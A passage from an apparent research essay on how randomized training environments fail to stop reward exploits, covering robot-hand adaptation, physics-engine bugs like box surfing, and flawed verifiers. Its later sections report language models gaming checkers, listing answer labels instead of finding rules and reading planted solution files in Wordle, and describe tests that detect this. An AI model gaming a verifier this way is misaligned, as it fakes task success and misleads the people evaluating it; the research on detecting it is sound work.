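Inference can also be a separate step. Peng and colleagues describe a system by Yu, Liu and Turk in which one network estimates parameters such as mass and friction from recent states and actions, and the policy receives the estimates as extra inputs. This method, called explicit online system identification, requires the designer to decide in advance which parameters to estimate, but a real robot may differ from the simulator in other ways. An LSTM can store any useful information, but researchers can't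 directly read what it has stored.

### Automatic domain randomization

The randomization ranges for the robot hand came from months of manual tuning. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this tuning with automatic domain randomization (ADR), an algorithm that widens each range as the policy improves.

Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit. Both start at the value measured on the real robot, so at first there is only one variant. From time to time the algorithm sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others from their current ranges, and records how many targets the policy reaches. Once it has enough results for that limit, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if their average is above a high threshold, and back in if the average is below a low threshold. By the end, the simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14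 metres per second squared, and the Rubik's cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm across.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the variation with a quantity they call ADR entropy, the average of the logarithms of the d range widths:

entropy = (1/d) · Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

On the original block task, entropy rose from −0.88 to 0.13 in one run of about two weeks, making the typical range 2.7 times as wide. The average number of targets reached on the real hand rose from 1.4 to 13.3, but the policy had also trained for much longer by then. A fairer comparison is with a policy that had hand-chosen ranges and the same training time, which averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and only 2.7 in reality. The ADR policy averaged 40.5 in the same simulation, so the two policies were nearly equal there despite a fivefold difference on the real hand. When the team retested the 2018 policy on the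 hand, its average had fallen from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed.

Another ADR policy, trained for months at a larger scale, averaged 32 targets with the block. A separate ADR policy, trained on the Rubik's cube, solved a thoroughly scrambled cube in 2 of 10 attempts and completed at least half the required moves in 6 of 10. An existing program worked out the moves, so the policy only had to manipulate the cube.

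Starting with narrow ranges also made learning faster. New policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges from different stages of the ADR run took longer to learn when the ranges were wider.

However, ADR widens a parameter's range when the policy scores well at the limit of that range, whether the score comes from skill or from an exploit. It also varies only the parameters on its list, although that list included random disturbances meant to represent effects the simulator lacked.

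### Tests for what a policy has inferred

A higher score with memory suggests that the policy infers the physics, but there could be other explanations. Andrychowicz and colleagues looked directly for information about the physics in the LSTM's internal state. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, they could tell from that state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases.

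Akkaya and colleagues did this more systematically. They trained a small network to predict a parameter from the policy's internal state, then tested it in new simulated environments. At the start of an episode, its predictions were hardly better than guesses. Later it predicted the cube's size with over 80 percent accuracy, but its weight with only 50 to 60 percent. Weight was easier to predict from the block policy, possibly because that policy tossed the block around, whereas the Rubik's cube policy moved more deliberately. The policies seem to have stored what was useful for their way of moving. Accuracy in predicting block size also rose from 68 to 83 percent as ADR widened the ranges.

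They also interfered with the policy while it ran. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. These times come only from trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, difficult variants would drop out early, and even a policy that never adapted would seem to improve.

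- Wiping the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips made the next flip slower, after which the policy recovered. It rarely dropped the cube.
- Drawing new physics at those points while leaving the memory intact also made it slower, and it dropped the cube more often. The policy was probably still using movements suited to the old physics.
- Disabling a random joint caused many more failures at first. The failure rate then fell as the policy adjusted, but it never did as well as an undamaged hand.

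Together with the predictions from internal states, these tests are strong evidence that the policy identifies aspects of its variant and acts accordingly. The physics in the second test was no harder on average than before, but the policy's memory now contained information about a different variant.

### Policy D and the price of identification

In the constructed example so far, policy A uses no exploits and averages 10 points, B uses a loophole in one variant out of 50 and averages 0.6, and C uses a flaw present in every variant and averages 14. Suppose a fourth policy, D, loses 5 points identifying which variant it is in, then gains 30 from a trick that works in that variant. If every variant has such a trick, D nets 25 points and beats the others. If none of the tricks does anything useful, D's score overstates its worth on the intended task by 25 points, compared with 12 for C.

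Often only some variants will have a trick. If their share is q, and D falls back on C's flaw in the rest, its average is

30q + 14(1 − q) − 5 = 9 + 16q

D's average exceeds C's 14 points when q is more than 5/16, or about 31 percent. If B's loophole is the only trick available, q is 0.02 and D averages 9.32, so identification isn't worthwhile. If designers repair the shared flaw, D falls back on honest play and averages 5 + 20q, which beats A's 10 points once q exceeds 25 percent. In this example, removing the shared exploit slightly lowers the value of q at which a conditional exploit becomes worthwhile.

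Longer episodes also help D. If an episode lasts twice as long and all the rewards double, identification still reduces the total reward by 5 points, and the share of variants that D needs in order to beat C falls to about 16 percent.

Training must also be able to find D. With 50 equally likely variants, each with its own trick, a policy that gives up points to identify its variant but has learned only a few tricks scores less than C. It must learn 16 tricks before it scores higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps and may never reach that number. But if a policy already identifies its variant to perform the intended task, it loses no extra points by using that information for tricks. Each trick it learns in place of the shared exploit then immediately raises its average score by 0.32 points.

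Identifying the physics parameters took the robot hand little time. The 1.6 seconds lost on the first flip are less than 1 percent of the roughly 200 seconds that 50 flips take, and part of that delay came from the cube's random starting position.

A network's limited memory makes D less likely. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that with enough variants, a network can't store a special solution for each and so learns a general way of adapting. This makes thousands of unrelated tricks implausible, but one trick may work in many variants. If one movement exploits the simulator whenever friction is low and another whenever gravity is weak, a policy only needs to store both movements and roughly estimate friction and gravity.

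One recent training method would make D harder to learn, although its designers had a different purpose. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues object that conventional randomization shows the policy only one set of physical properties per episode. They train a robot to catch a ball on a flat plate by simulating several balls at once, for example ten, with different sizes, friction and bounciness. The balls all touch the same plate but not one another, and the reward is the average over all of them. A trick that works for only one ball in ten therefore earns a tenth of its usual reward. The method offers no protection against a flaw shared by all the balls, because a trick that works for every ball still earns its full reward. It also gives the policy little chance to learn movements suited to a particular ball, which could be a disadvantage in tasks where adaptation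 helps.

### Adaptation is shown, exploitation is inferred

The experiments with the arm and the hand show ordinary adaptation. Policies with memory did better on the real robots, where a trick based on a simulator error would usually fail. If the policies had used memory mainly to select such tricks, it should have helped in simulation but helped little on the real hand.

That doesn't rule out some exploitation alongside the adaptation. The 2018 hand policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 in reality, and part of that gap could come from movements that worked only in the simulator. It could equally come from worn parts, poor tracking or physics outside the training ranges. The tests of memory can't distinguish a policy that adapts legitimately from one that chooses an exploit to suit each variant, because both would store information about the variant, slow down after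 losing their memory, and fail more often when the physics changed without warning.

It is therefore an inference that randomized physics can lead a policy to learn a different simulator trick for each set of parameters. The reasons for inferring this are that the policies demonstrably identify some of their parameters and that training rewards any use of that information that raises the score. The case is simpler in games, where the Brute could store a separate route for each starting position.

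A more direct test would have to examine how the policy uses its estimate. Explicit system identification makes this easier because a researcher can keep the physics fixed and give the policy the estimates for another variant. A policy that does the task without exploits would then push a little too hard or too gently, while one that had learned separate exploits for different variants might switch to a quite different movement. Running that movement on the real robot would show whether it does the task.

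## Physics-engine and game bugs present in every variant

Bugs in the code that runs an environment are part of the shared error, so adding variants doesn't reduce them. Agents have found several such bugs, some in environments that varied a great deal. One recent project has responded by varying the physics engine itself.

### What a new friction value leaves unchanged

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolySim* that even extensive parameter randomization keeps training close to one simulator's version of physics. They single out its contact solver, time integrator and actuator models. The contact solver computes the forces between touching bodies, such as the floor's push on a foot that has sunk slightly into it. The time integrator advances positions and speeds in small steps, and the actuator model turns a command into a force. The rules for which bodies collide and which pass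 through each other are also fixed.

A weight on a spring shows why new parameters can't repair such code. Let x be the weight's distance from rest, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, uses a time step h and computes

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·(k/m)·x

The energy of the system is ½mv² + ½kx², and without friction it should stay constant. Substituting the new values gives

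new energy = (1 + h²k/m) · old energy

The simulated weight on its spring gains energy at every step. With a time step h of 0.01 seconds and a ratio of stiffness to mass, k/m, of 100, the energy grows by 1 percent per step, or 2.7 times in a second. Randomizing k and m changes how fast the energy grows, but it always grows. Randomizing the time step doesn't help either, because h² is always positive. An agent with a springy leg could learn to gain height by bouncing, and the trick would work in every variant.

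Physics engines generally use better integrators than this one, so their errors are smaller and harder to predict. An agent can still find a useful one by trial and error, without predicting it.

### Hide-and-seek in randomly built rooms

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each episode had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The program also randomized the walls, rooms, box shapes and the agents' starting positions.

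Agents could move, grab objects, or lock objects so that the other team couldn't move them. The hiders earned 1 point when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 96 of 240 time steps, the seekers were frozen and neither team earned or lost points.

The teams improved by playing each other. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. This took roughly 110 million episodes, and Baker and colleagues believed no further strategies would appear.

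After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and grab it. In this game, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it is not on the ground, and the box it holds moves with it. The seeker could therefore ride the box across the floor to the hiders' shelter and jump in. A person standing on a box can't do this, because pushing on the box from above produces an equal push in the other direction.

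The researchers called this box surfing. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on how we define the intended task. The seekers did find the hiders, as the reward intended, but they broke the physics that the game was supposed to imitate. A shared flaw can also go unnoticed for a long time. The movement rule was the same from the beginning, yet a test after 110 million episodes would have found no surfing.

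Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other tricks from OpenAI's announcement. The table combines Packt Hub's descriptions with those of Baker and colleagues, and adds an explanation from the news site Inverse of how the ramps left the arena.

| Trick | How it worked | Where the flaw was | What the designers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | A seeker rode a box by pushing itself along | Movement rule | No change described, but hiders learned to lock the boxes |
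| Endless running | A hider took a box as a shield and ran away from the play area | No cost for leaving | A reward of −10 for going outside an 18-metre square |
| Ramp removal | Hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls at certain angles | Contact physics | In a simpler version of the game, a penalty for taking objects outside |
| Ramp launch | A seeker ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and flew upwards | Probably contact physics | No change described |

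The same repair works in every variant, as the flaw does. The penalty for leaving the play area did not depend on where the walls or boxes were. The hiders' learned defence against surfing was less complete, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, which took 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

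In a related game, three hiders had to protect 50 randomly scattered food pellets from two seekers. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The seekers were again frozen at first, but the rules allowed the hiders to move them. The hiders pushed both seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This strategy didn't depend on where the pellets were, so randomizing their positions didn't prevent it.

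### More variation led to more surfing

Baker and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the random rooms helped to produce box surfing. They trained agents with different amounts of randomization and counted how many of the six strategies appeared. Box surfing was the fifth strategy, and the defence against it was the sixth.

| Team size | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies that appeared |
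|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Surfing appeared in all three settings with random walls and in none of the four without walls. The comparison doesn't isolate randomness, because a world without walls also gives hiders less to build with, and Baker and colleagues list no setting with fixed walls. They found that a broader range of worlds helped agents discover how to use tools, although it gave them more to learn. That explanation fits the order of events, since a seeker has to be good at handling ramps and boxes before it can surf, and it has little reason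 to try until the hiders have locked the ramps away. Randomization helped the agents acquire skills, which they could then use to exploit the movement rule.

Baker and colleagues conclude that agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in an environment's design. They recommend research into generating environments without such inaccuracies, which is a different aim from generating more environments.

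### A million points in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to change their colour and moves to the next round when all have changed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a search method from the 1970s. In each training iteration, their program played one game with each of 798 randomly altered copies of a network, then took a weighted average of the 50 best as the next network.

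One of the resulting networks finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next round. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before the episode reached its time limit. The researchers didn't know why.

The only randomness described in the game was at the start, when the player stood idle for up to 30 random steps. The network played 30 games with different starts. The bug was in the game's code every time, but the network triggered it in only 8 games, and the other 22 ended with a low score. Every variant can therefore share a flaw even if a particular way of exploiting it works in only about a quarter of them.

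That was still enough to win easily. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points over its 30 test games, and the second best averaged 16,673. A trick worth a million points would beat that second average even if it worked in only one game out of 50. The training method also did little to penalize unreliability, because it scored each candidate on a single game. Averaging over several trials, as Jakobi proposed, would have measured reliability better, but an average of 263,242 would still have come first.

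The idle steps provided little effective randomization for most networks. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested two evolution strategies on Q\*bert after one hour and after five hours of training, with three runs of each. In nine of these twelve cases, all 30 test games ended with the same score. Sticky actions, which delay moves at random throughout the game, would probably have disrupted the blinking-platform trick more than idle steps did, but they wouldn't have removed the bug.

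Another network in the same study exploited the rules of Q\*bert rather than a programming error. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the network could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The trick depends on how the enemy behaves and how the game awards lives, and neither changes with the starting conditions.

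### Training in three physics engines at once

Lei and colleagues built PolySim to vary the parts of a simulator that parameter randomization leaves fixed. It trains a single policy in several physics engines in parallel. One program updates the policy while others run the engines, and a layer between them translates commands and measurements so that the policy receives the same kind of input from every engine.

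They trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid to reproduce 14 reference motions of varying difficulty. They used Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis for training and kept MuJoCo for testing. An attempt failed if the robot's body parts were ever, on average, more than half a metre from their reference positions. For this comparison they didn't randomize any parameters. The table gives success rates in percent.

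| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |

Policies trained in one physics engine performed almost perfectly in that engine but much worse in others. Training in Genesis, Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym together raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56.4 percent, which was 44.3 percentage points higher than training in Genesis alone, 52.8 higher than Isaac Sim alone and 6.4 higher than Isaac Gym alone.

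The last of these gains is the relevant one for judging whether variety helped, and it amounts to about one motion out of 14. Isaac Gym alone gave 50 percent, so the large gains over the other two engines may come mostly from adding Isaac Gym. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together also suggests that variety added little, since it did slightly worse in MuJoCo than training in Genesis alone. In other tests, however, combining engines was clearly better than using the best one alone. Isaac Sim and Genesis together reached 40 percent in Isaac Gym, compared with 14.3 and 4.3 percent separately, and Isaac Gym and Genesis together reached 82.9 percent in Isaac Sim, more than either engine alone.

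For a single motion, named Kobe, Lei and colleagues also compared their method with parameter randomization. With randomized parameters, policies trained in Isaac Gym alone and in Isaac Sim alone each succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo. A policy trained in both engines also succeeded in 10 percent, although it followed the motion more closely. Adding Genesis as a third training engine raised success to 100 percent. Because the comparison covers only one motion, it is weak evidence about the average motion. It also lacks a policy trained in one engine without randomization, so it doesn't show how much the randomized parameters contributed.

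Training in the engines one after another worked badly. In tests on five motions, it brought gains of only 3.5 percent in Isaac Sim and 4.9 percent in Genesis when the policy had not trained in those engines, and results in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo got worse. Lei and colleagues attribute the poor results to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Training in one engine at a time also lets the policy learn, at each stage, behavior that works only in that engine.

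Parallel training iterations take little longer than those in the slowest engine alone. One iteration in all three engines took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 in Genesis alone, though Isaac Gym alone took 2.1. Lei and colleagues also ran policies on a real G1 and report that all of them worked without further training. Those policies were trained with randomized parameters as well as several engines, and no single-engine policy was tested for comparison, so the real-robot runs don't measure the effect of the extra engines.

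### When a mixture of engines is closer to reality

Lei and colleagues support their method with a theorem that a mixture of engines has a sim-to-real gap no larger than that of the best single engine. They define this gap as the largest difference, over all policies, between the return in simulation and the return in reality.

For a given state and action, let T₀ be the distribution of next states in reality and Tᵢ the distribution in engine i. The mixture is

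T = w₁T₁ + … + w_N T_N, with weights that add up to 1

The proof measures an engine's error for each state and action by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn the engine's distribution into the real one. The engine's overall error is the largest of these distances, and the sim-to-real gap is at most a constant times this error. The strict gain comes from assuming that some mixture has a smaller overall error than every single engine.

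Opposite errors don't cancel with this distance. Suppose a real box slides 10 cm after a push, while one engine moves it 8 cm and another 12 cm. An equal mixture of the two moves it 8 cm half the time and 12 cm the other half. Every outcome is 2 cm from the truth, so the mixture's error is also 2 cm. When a situation has only one real outcome, the mixture's error is the weighted average of the engines' errors, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

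A mixture can still have a smaller largest error than either engine if the engines are wrong in different situations. If one engine is 2 cm off on ice and exact on carpet, and the other is the reverse, an equal mixture is 1 cm off on both. But if both engines are 2 cm off on ice, no choice of weights brings the error there below 2 cm.

The weights also matter. The theorem is stated for a mixture in general, but its proof uses the best one. Suppose one engine is never more than 1 cm off and another is 5 cm off in some situation. An equal mixture is at least 2.5 cm off there, so its overall error is larger than the first engine's. Finding good weights would require data from the real robot, and Lei and colleagues don't describe how to do it.

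The proof's step from error to return is also unjustified. A smaller upper bound on the sim-to-real gap doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, so the proof relies on the assertion that the bound is tight for the best single engine. That may be false, because an engine can be badly wrong about something that never affects the reward, such as how far a discarded box slides, and its true gap could then be zero. Given the assumption and the right weights, the argument supports the weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that PolySim has a tighter upper bound.

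The theorem's mixture also differs from PolySim's training, because it selects an engine at random at every time step, while PolySim runs each attempt in a single engine. A trick that needs 20 consecutive steps in Isaac Gym would get them about once in 3.5 billion tries if one of three engines were picked at random at every step. In PolySim's training, it gets them in every attempt that runs in Isaac Gym.

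A policy in PolySim may therefore have time to recognize its engine. In the constructed example, the honest policy scores 10 everywhere, while the exploit scores 14 where its flaw exists and 2 elsewhere. If one of three equally common engines has the flaw, always using the exploit averages 6, which is worse than honest play. A policy that uses the exploit only in the flawed engine and plays honestly in the others averages about 11.3, provided it loses few points while identifying the engine. Lei and colleagues don't test whether their policies distinguish between engines.

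### Poor transfer is not proof of an exploit

The drop from 95.7 percent in Isaac Sim to 3.6 percent in MuJoCo shows that the policies depended on something about Isaac Sim, but it doesn't show that they exploited an error, as with the robot arm and the hand. PolySim's task, like Laikago's, leaves little room for exploits because the robot has to follow a prescribed motion.

One of PolySim's results fits imprecise learning better than exploitation. Adding Genesis to Isaac Gym reduced the average error in body position within Isaac Gym from 140 to 109 mm. If the original policy had profited from a flaw in Isaac Gym, giving up the trick should have made its performance there worse. (The errors measured relative to the robot's own centre rose slightly, from 50.0 to 51.9 mm, so the improvement wasn't uniform.)

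Exploitation may be more widespread. Muratore and colleagues report a hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the solutions with the highest scores in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly. But a low score in another environment is not enough to show that a given policy does this. In hide-and-seek, researchers could watch a seeker glide across the floor and identify the rule that allowed it. For a walking robot, they could rerun the policy in the same engine with a smaller time step, which reduces the integrator's error and changes little else. A sharp fall in the score would suggest that the policy relied on that error, and researchers could then examine the forces and energy to see whether the robot had been benefiting from any that had no physical source.

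### Flaws that several engines have in common

Using three engines helps only against flaws that some of them lack. In the constructed example, honest play outscored the exploit only if more than a third of the variants lacked the flaw, so one engine without the flaw out of three would not be enough.

Two engines can have the same flaw because they share code. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both come from NVIDIA, and Lei and colleagues don't say how much code the two engines share. The success rates suggest that they differ in important ways, because a policy trained in Genesis did much better in Isaac Sim than one trained in Isaac Gym did. They could still have a common bug in a less conspicuous part.

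Engines written independently can still share assumptions, and PolySim adds more by design. It aligns the engines' friction and contact settings, motor models, controller gains, gravity, time steps and robot descriptions as far as possible so that one policy can train in all of them. The remaining variation comes largely from the contact solvers and integrators. If the robot description gives the wrong weight for a leg, or the motor model omits an effect, every engine has the same error. Randomizing parameters can compensate for the wrong weight, which is a good reason to combine it with training across engines, but neither method supplies the missing effect.

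Physics engines may share some weaknesses. Collins and colleagues, cited by Muratore and colleagues, compared five engines with measurements of a real robot. The engines modelled the robot's control and its own movement accurately, but modelled its dynamic interactions with objects less well. A policy could use the same trick in all of the engines if their errors in these interactions are similar, but a trick that works in one should fail in another if the errors differ.

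A flaw can also lie outside the engine. Box surfing came from the hide-and-seek game's own movement rule, so a faithful copy of the game in another engine would still allow it. The copy would also allow running away with a box. Only the two ramp tricks seem to depend on how an engine handles contact, so only they might disappear.

### Testing in an engine that training never used

Many designers train a policy in one engine and test it in a second before they try it on a robot. ProtoMotions' *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim*, a guide to a software framework for training simulated humanoids, presents this as a routine step in which users train one policy with randomized parameters and one without in Isaac Gym, then run both in another engine, Newton. Testing in a second engine is much cheaper than testing on a real robot and avoids the risk of a falling robot injuring someone.

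According to the guide, a policy that works across simulators has learned robust dynamics instead of overfitting to the physics of Isaac Gym. However, success in a second simulator rules out overfitting to Isaac Gym only where the two engines differ. The policy may still rely on something both engines get wrong, so its success doesn't prove that it has learned robust dynamics.

A failure is also ambiguous, because it could come from a defect in the test rather than in the policy. ProtoMotions warns that its Newton support is at an early stage and that users may see physics artefacts because the developers haven't spent much time tuning the solver. Running the policy in several other engines would help to show whether the test or the policy caused the failure, but the engines should be as unrelated as possible. The guide describes Newton as MuJoCo-based, so passing in both is weaker evidence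 than passing in two engines with no common origin.

An engine is also useful for testing only if it isn't used in training. If designers add MuJoCo to the training mixture after a policy fails there, the next policy's success in MuJoCo no longer indicates how it will do in unfamiliar physics. The same happens more slowly if they keep adjusting training until the MuJoCo score improves, because they are selecting policies by that score.

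## Graders shared by every generated task

A generator can build a new dungeon, puzzle or programming task for every episode, but usually the same code checks whether the agent has succeeded. A mistake in that code affects every task it grades. Switching physics engines doesn't fix the mistake if the same grader still scores the result.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

NetHack is a game that generates a new dungeon each time someone plays. The NetHack Learning Environment, a research platform built on the game, includes a task in which the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing on the way. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reported the first progress on this task without demonstrations by human players.

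Motif adds a reward for promising events to the task's own reward. Klissarov and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 read pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and pick the one that suggested more progress. They then trained a reward model on these choices to supply the added reward. The resulting agents completed the Oracle task in about 30 percent of episodes but almost never went past the first level of the dungeon.

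Instead, the agent survived on the first level for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like randomly chosen characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough and the monster took on the Oracle's appearance before the hallucination wore off, the game marked the task complete. The check tested only whether a character next to the agent appeared to be the Oracle.

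Every dungeon had different rooms and monsters, so the agent couldn't have memorized a route. It had learned a general skill for passing a check that was the same in every dungeon. The trick needed a lot of luck, which may be why it worked in only 30 percent of episodes. But the other methods that Klissarov and colleagues tried hardly ever completed the task, so the trick was still the best policy that training had found.

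An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found the trick, although every game contained the flaw. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers thought the extra reward made the agent explore further and reach rarer parts of the game. Similarly, the seekers in hide-and-seek began box surfing only after they had learned other skills.

Klissarov and colleagues also reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning. With the new wording, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The dungeon generator and the check had not changed, so not every training run will necessarily exploit a shared flaw.

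Finally, they repaired the check by requiring that the agent not be hallucinating. This one condition closed the loophole in every dungeon the game could generate. Agents trained with the repaired check still completed the task, though less often than before.

### A generator and a verifier for each kind of puzzle

Developers who train language models with RLVR have adopted procedural generation on a large scale. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators for problems in algebra, geometry, logic, graph theory and games. Each generator has a verifier, a program that checks the answer. The generators can vary a problem's difficulty, structure, and superficial features such as variable names.

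*RLVE* (2025) formalizes this design by defining an environment as a triple E = (I, P, R), where I is a template for the question, P is a program that generates problems to fill the template, and R is the verifier. In one example, P draws a list of numbers and the model must sort them in ascending order. Harder problems have longer lists.

Stojanovski and colleagues argue that fresh problems eliminate concerns about memorization, because no two are identical. This is a good defence against a model that stores answers. They also expect tasks with many possible solutions to reduce reward hacking. Such tasks should make lucky guesses rarer, but they don't correct a mistake in R.

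Suppose the verifier for the sorting task checks only whether the answer is in ascending order. A single number always passes, because a list of one is always in order. In the notation of the opening section, this answer has a universality of u(h) = 1. The generator can draw more lists, make them longer and reword the question, and the same answer will still earn full reward on every problem. Also checking that the answer contains the same numbers as the question would fix this flaw in all the problems at once.

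Reasoning Gym shows how quickly a model can learn something that every task rewards. Correct answers earned 1.0 and correct formatting earned 0.2. Rewards jumped at the start of training, partly because the models learned the format first. The designers wanted good formatting, so this was not an exploit. But a loophole common to all tasks would have the same advantage over task-specific skills such as factoring polynomials, because the model could practise it on every problem.

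Stojanovski and colleagues kept the formatting reward out of their test scores and also tested their models on benchmarks from outside Reasoning Gym. After training on generated mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 58.2 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, up from 48.5 percent. A flaw peculiar to Reasoning Gym's verifiers couldn't have produced that gain. Llama-3.2-3B improved by only 1.1 percentage points.

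Using many verifiers limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them. In RLVE each environment defines its own verifier, and *TRON* (2026) pairs generators with verifiers in 520 environments for questions about images. If all 520 environments supply the same number of training problems, a flaw in one verifier affects about 0.2 percent of the problems. A flaw in code that all the environments share, such as the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text, would still affect every problem.

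A model can also learn a separate exploit for each flawed verifier. A language model can recognize a sorting problem by reading the question, whereas the robot hand had to handle a block to infer its size. Conditional exploits are therefore easier to learn here than in robotics.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a shared exploit of this kind in SLR-Bench, a set of generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and features of their cars, such as colour and length, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". It writes the rule in a formal language so that a program can check it.

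Many correct rules can be written in more than one way, so comparing the answer with a stored solution would reject some correct answers. Verifiers in this field generally apply the rule to the trains in the puzzle instead and accept it if every train gets the correct label, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification. A model can pass without finding any rule by copying the labels from the question, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

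Some models did that. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it contains car 0_1, or car 1_1, or car 2_1", with one alternative for each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues consider this version more worrying because it looks like a legitimate answer.

They developed isomorphic perturbation testing to detect both versions. It checks the model's finished answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name. Train 0 might become t1, but its red car is still red and it is still eastbound. A rule about red cars works equally well on both puzzles, but a list of the old names fails on the second because no train there has them. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

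Each model received 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. In the table, "solved" means the answer also passed after renaming. OpenAI has not published full training details for its models, so their entries in the second column are presumed.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest tier, solved | Hardest tier, shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
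| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 32B and 7B | Yes | 0 | 2% and 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | No | 0 | 2 to 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 chat | Presumably not | 0 | 0 to 14% | 0% |

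Because of the flaw, GPT-5 nano would appear to solve about 77 percent of the hardest puzzles under the ordinary verifier, although it found a valid rule for only 3 percent.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. No model without that training used it, but neither did two OLMo models trained with RLVR, so RLVR doesn't always produce the shortcut. OLMo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo 3, used it 13 times. The models also differ in size and in how long they reason, and GPT-5 mini used the shortcut more often when it reasoned for longer.

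Difficulty had a strong effect. About 70 percent of the shortcuts GPT-5 mini took at high effort were in the hardest tier, where finding a rule takes the most work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found the same tendency in three puzzle games, including Wordle, in which players guess a secret word. They planted a bug in the game's code and a file containing the solution, then made the games harder in five steps. Most of the language models they tested used these flaws more often as the games got harder.

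They also had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. Once a model had read the solution file in one game, it almost always did so again. The habit carries over easily because the answer is still in a file when the secret word changes.

### Training with the stricter verifier

To find out whether the verifier causes the shortcut, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by a verifier that checked the renamed puzzle. The runs were otherwise identical. During both, they recorded the reward each verifier would have given, out of a maximum of 10.

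With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the stricter verifier, the two scores stayed close throughout.

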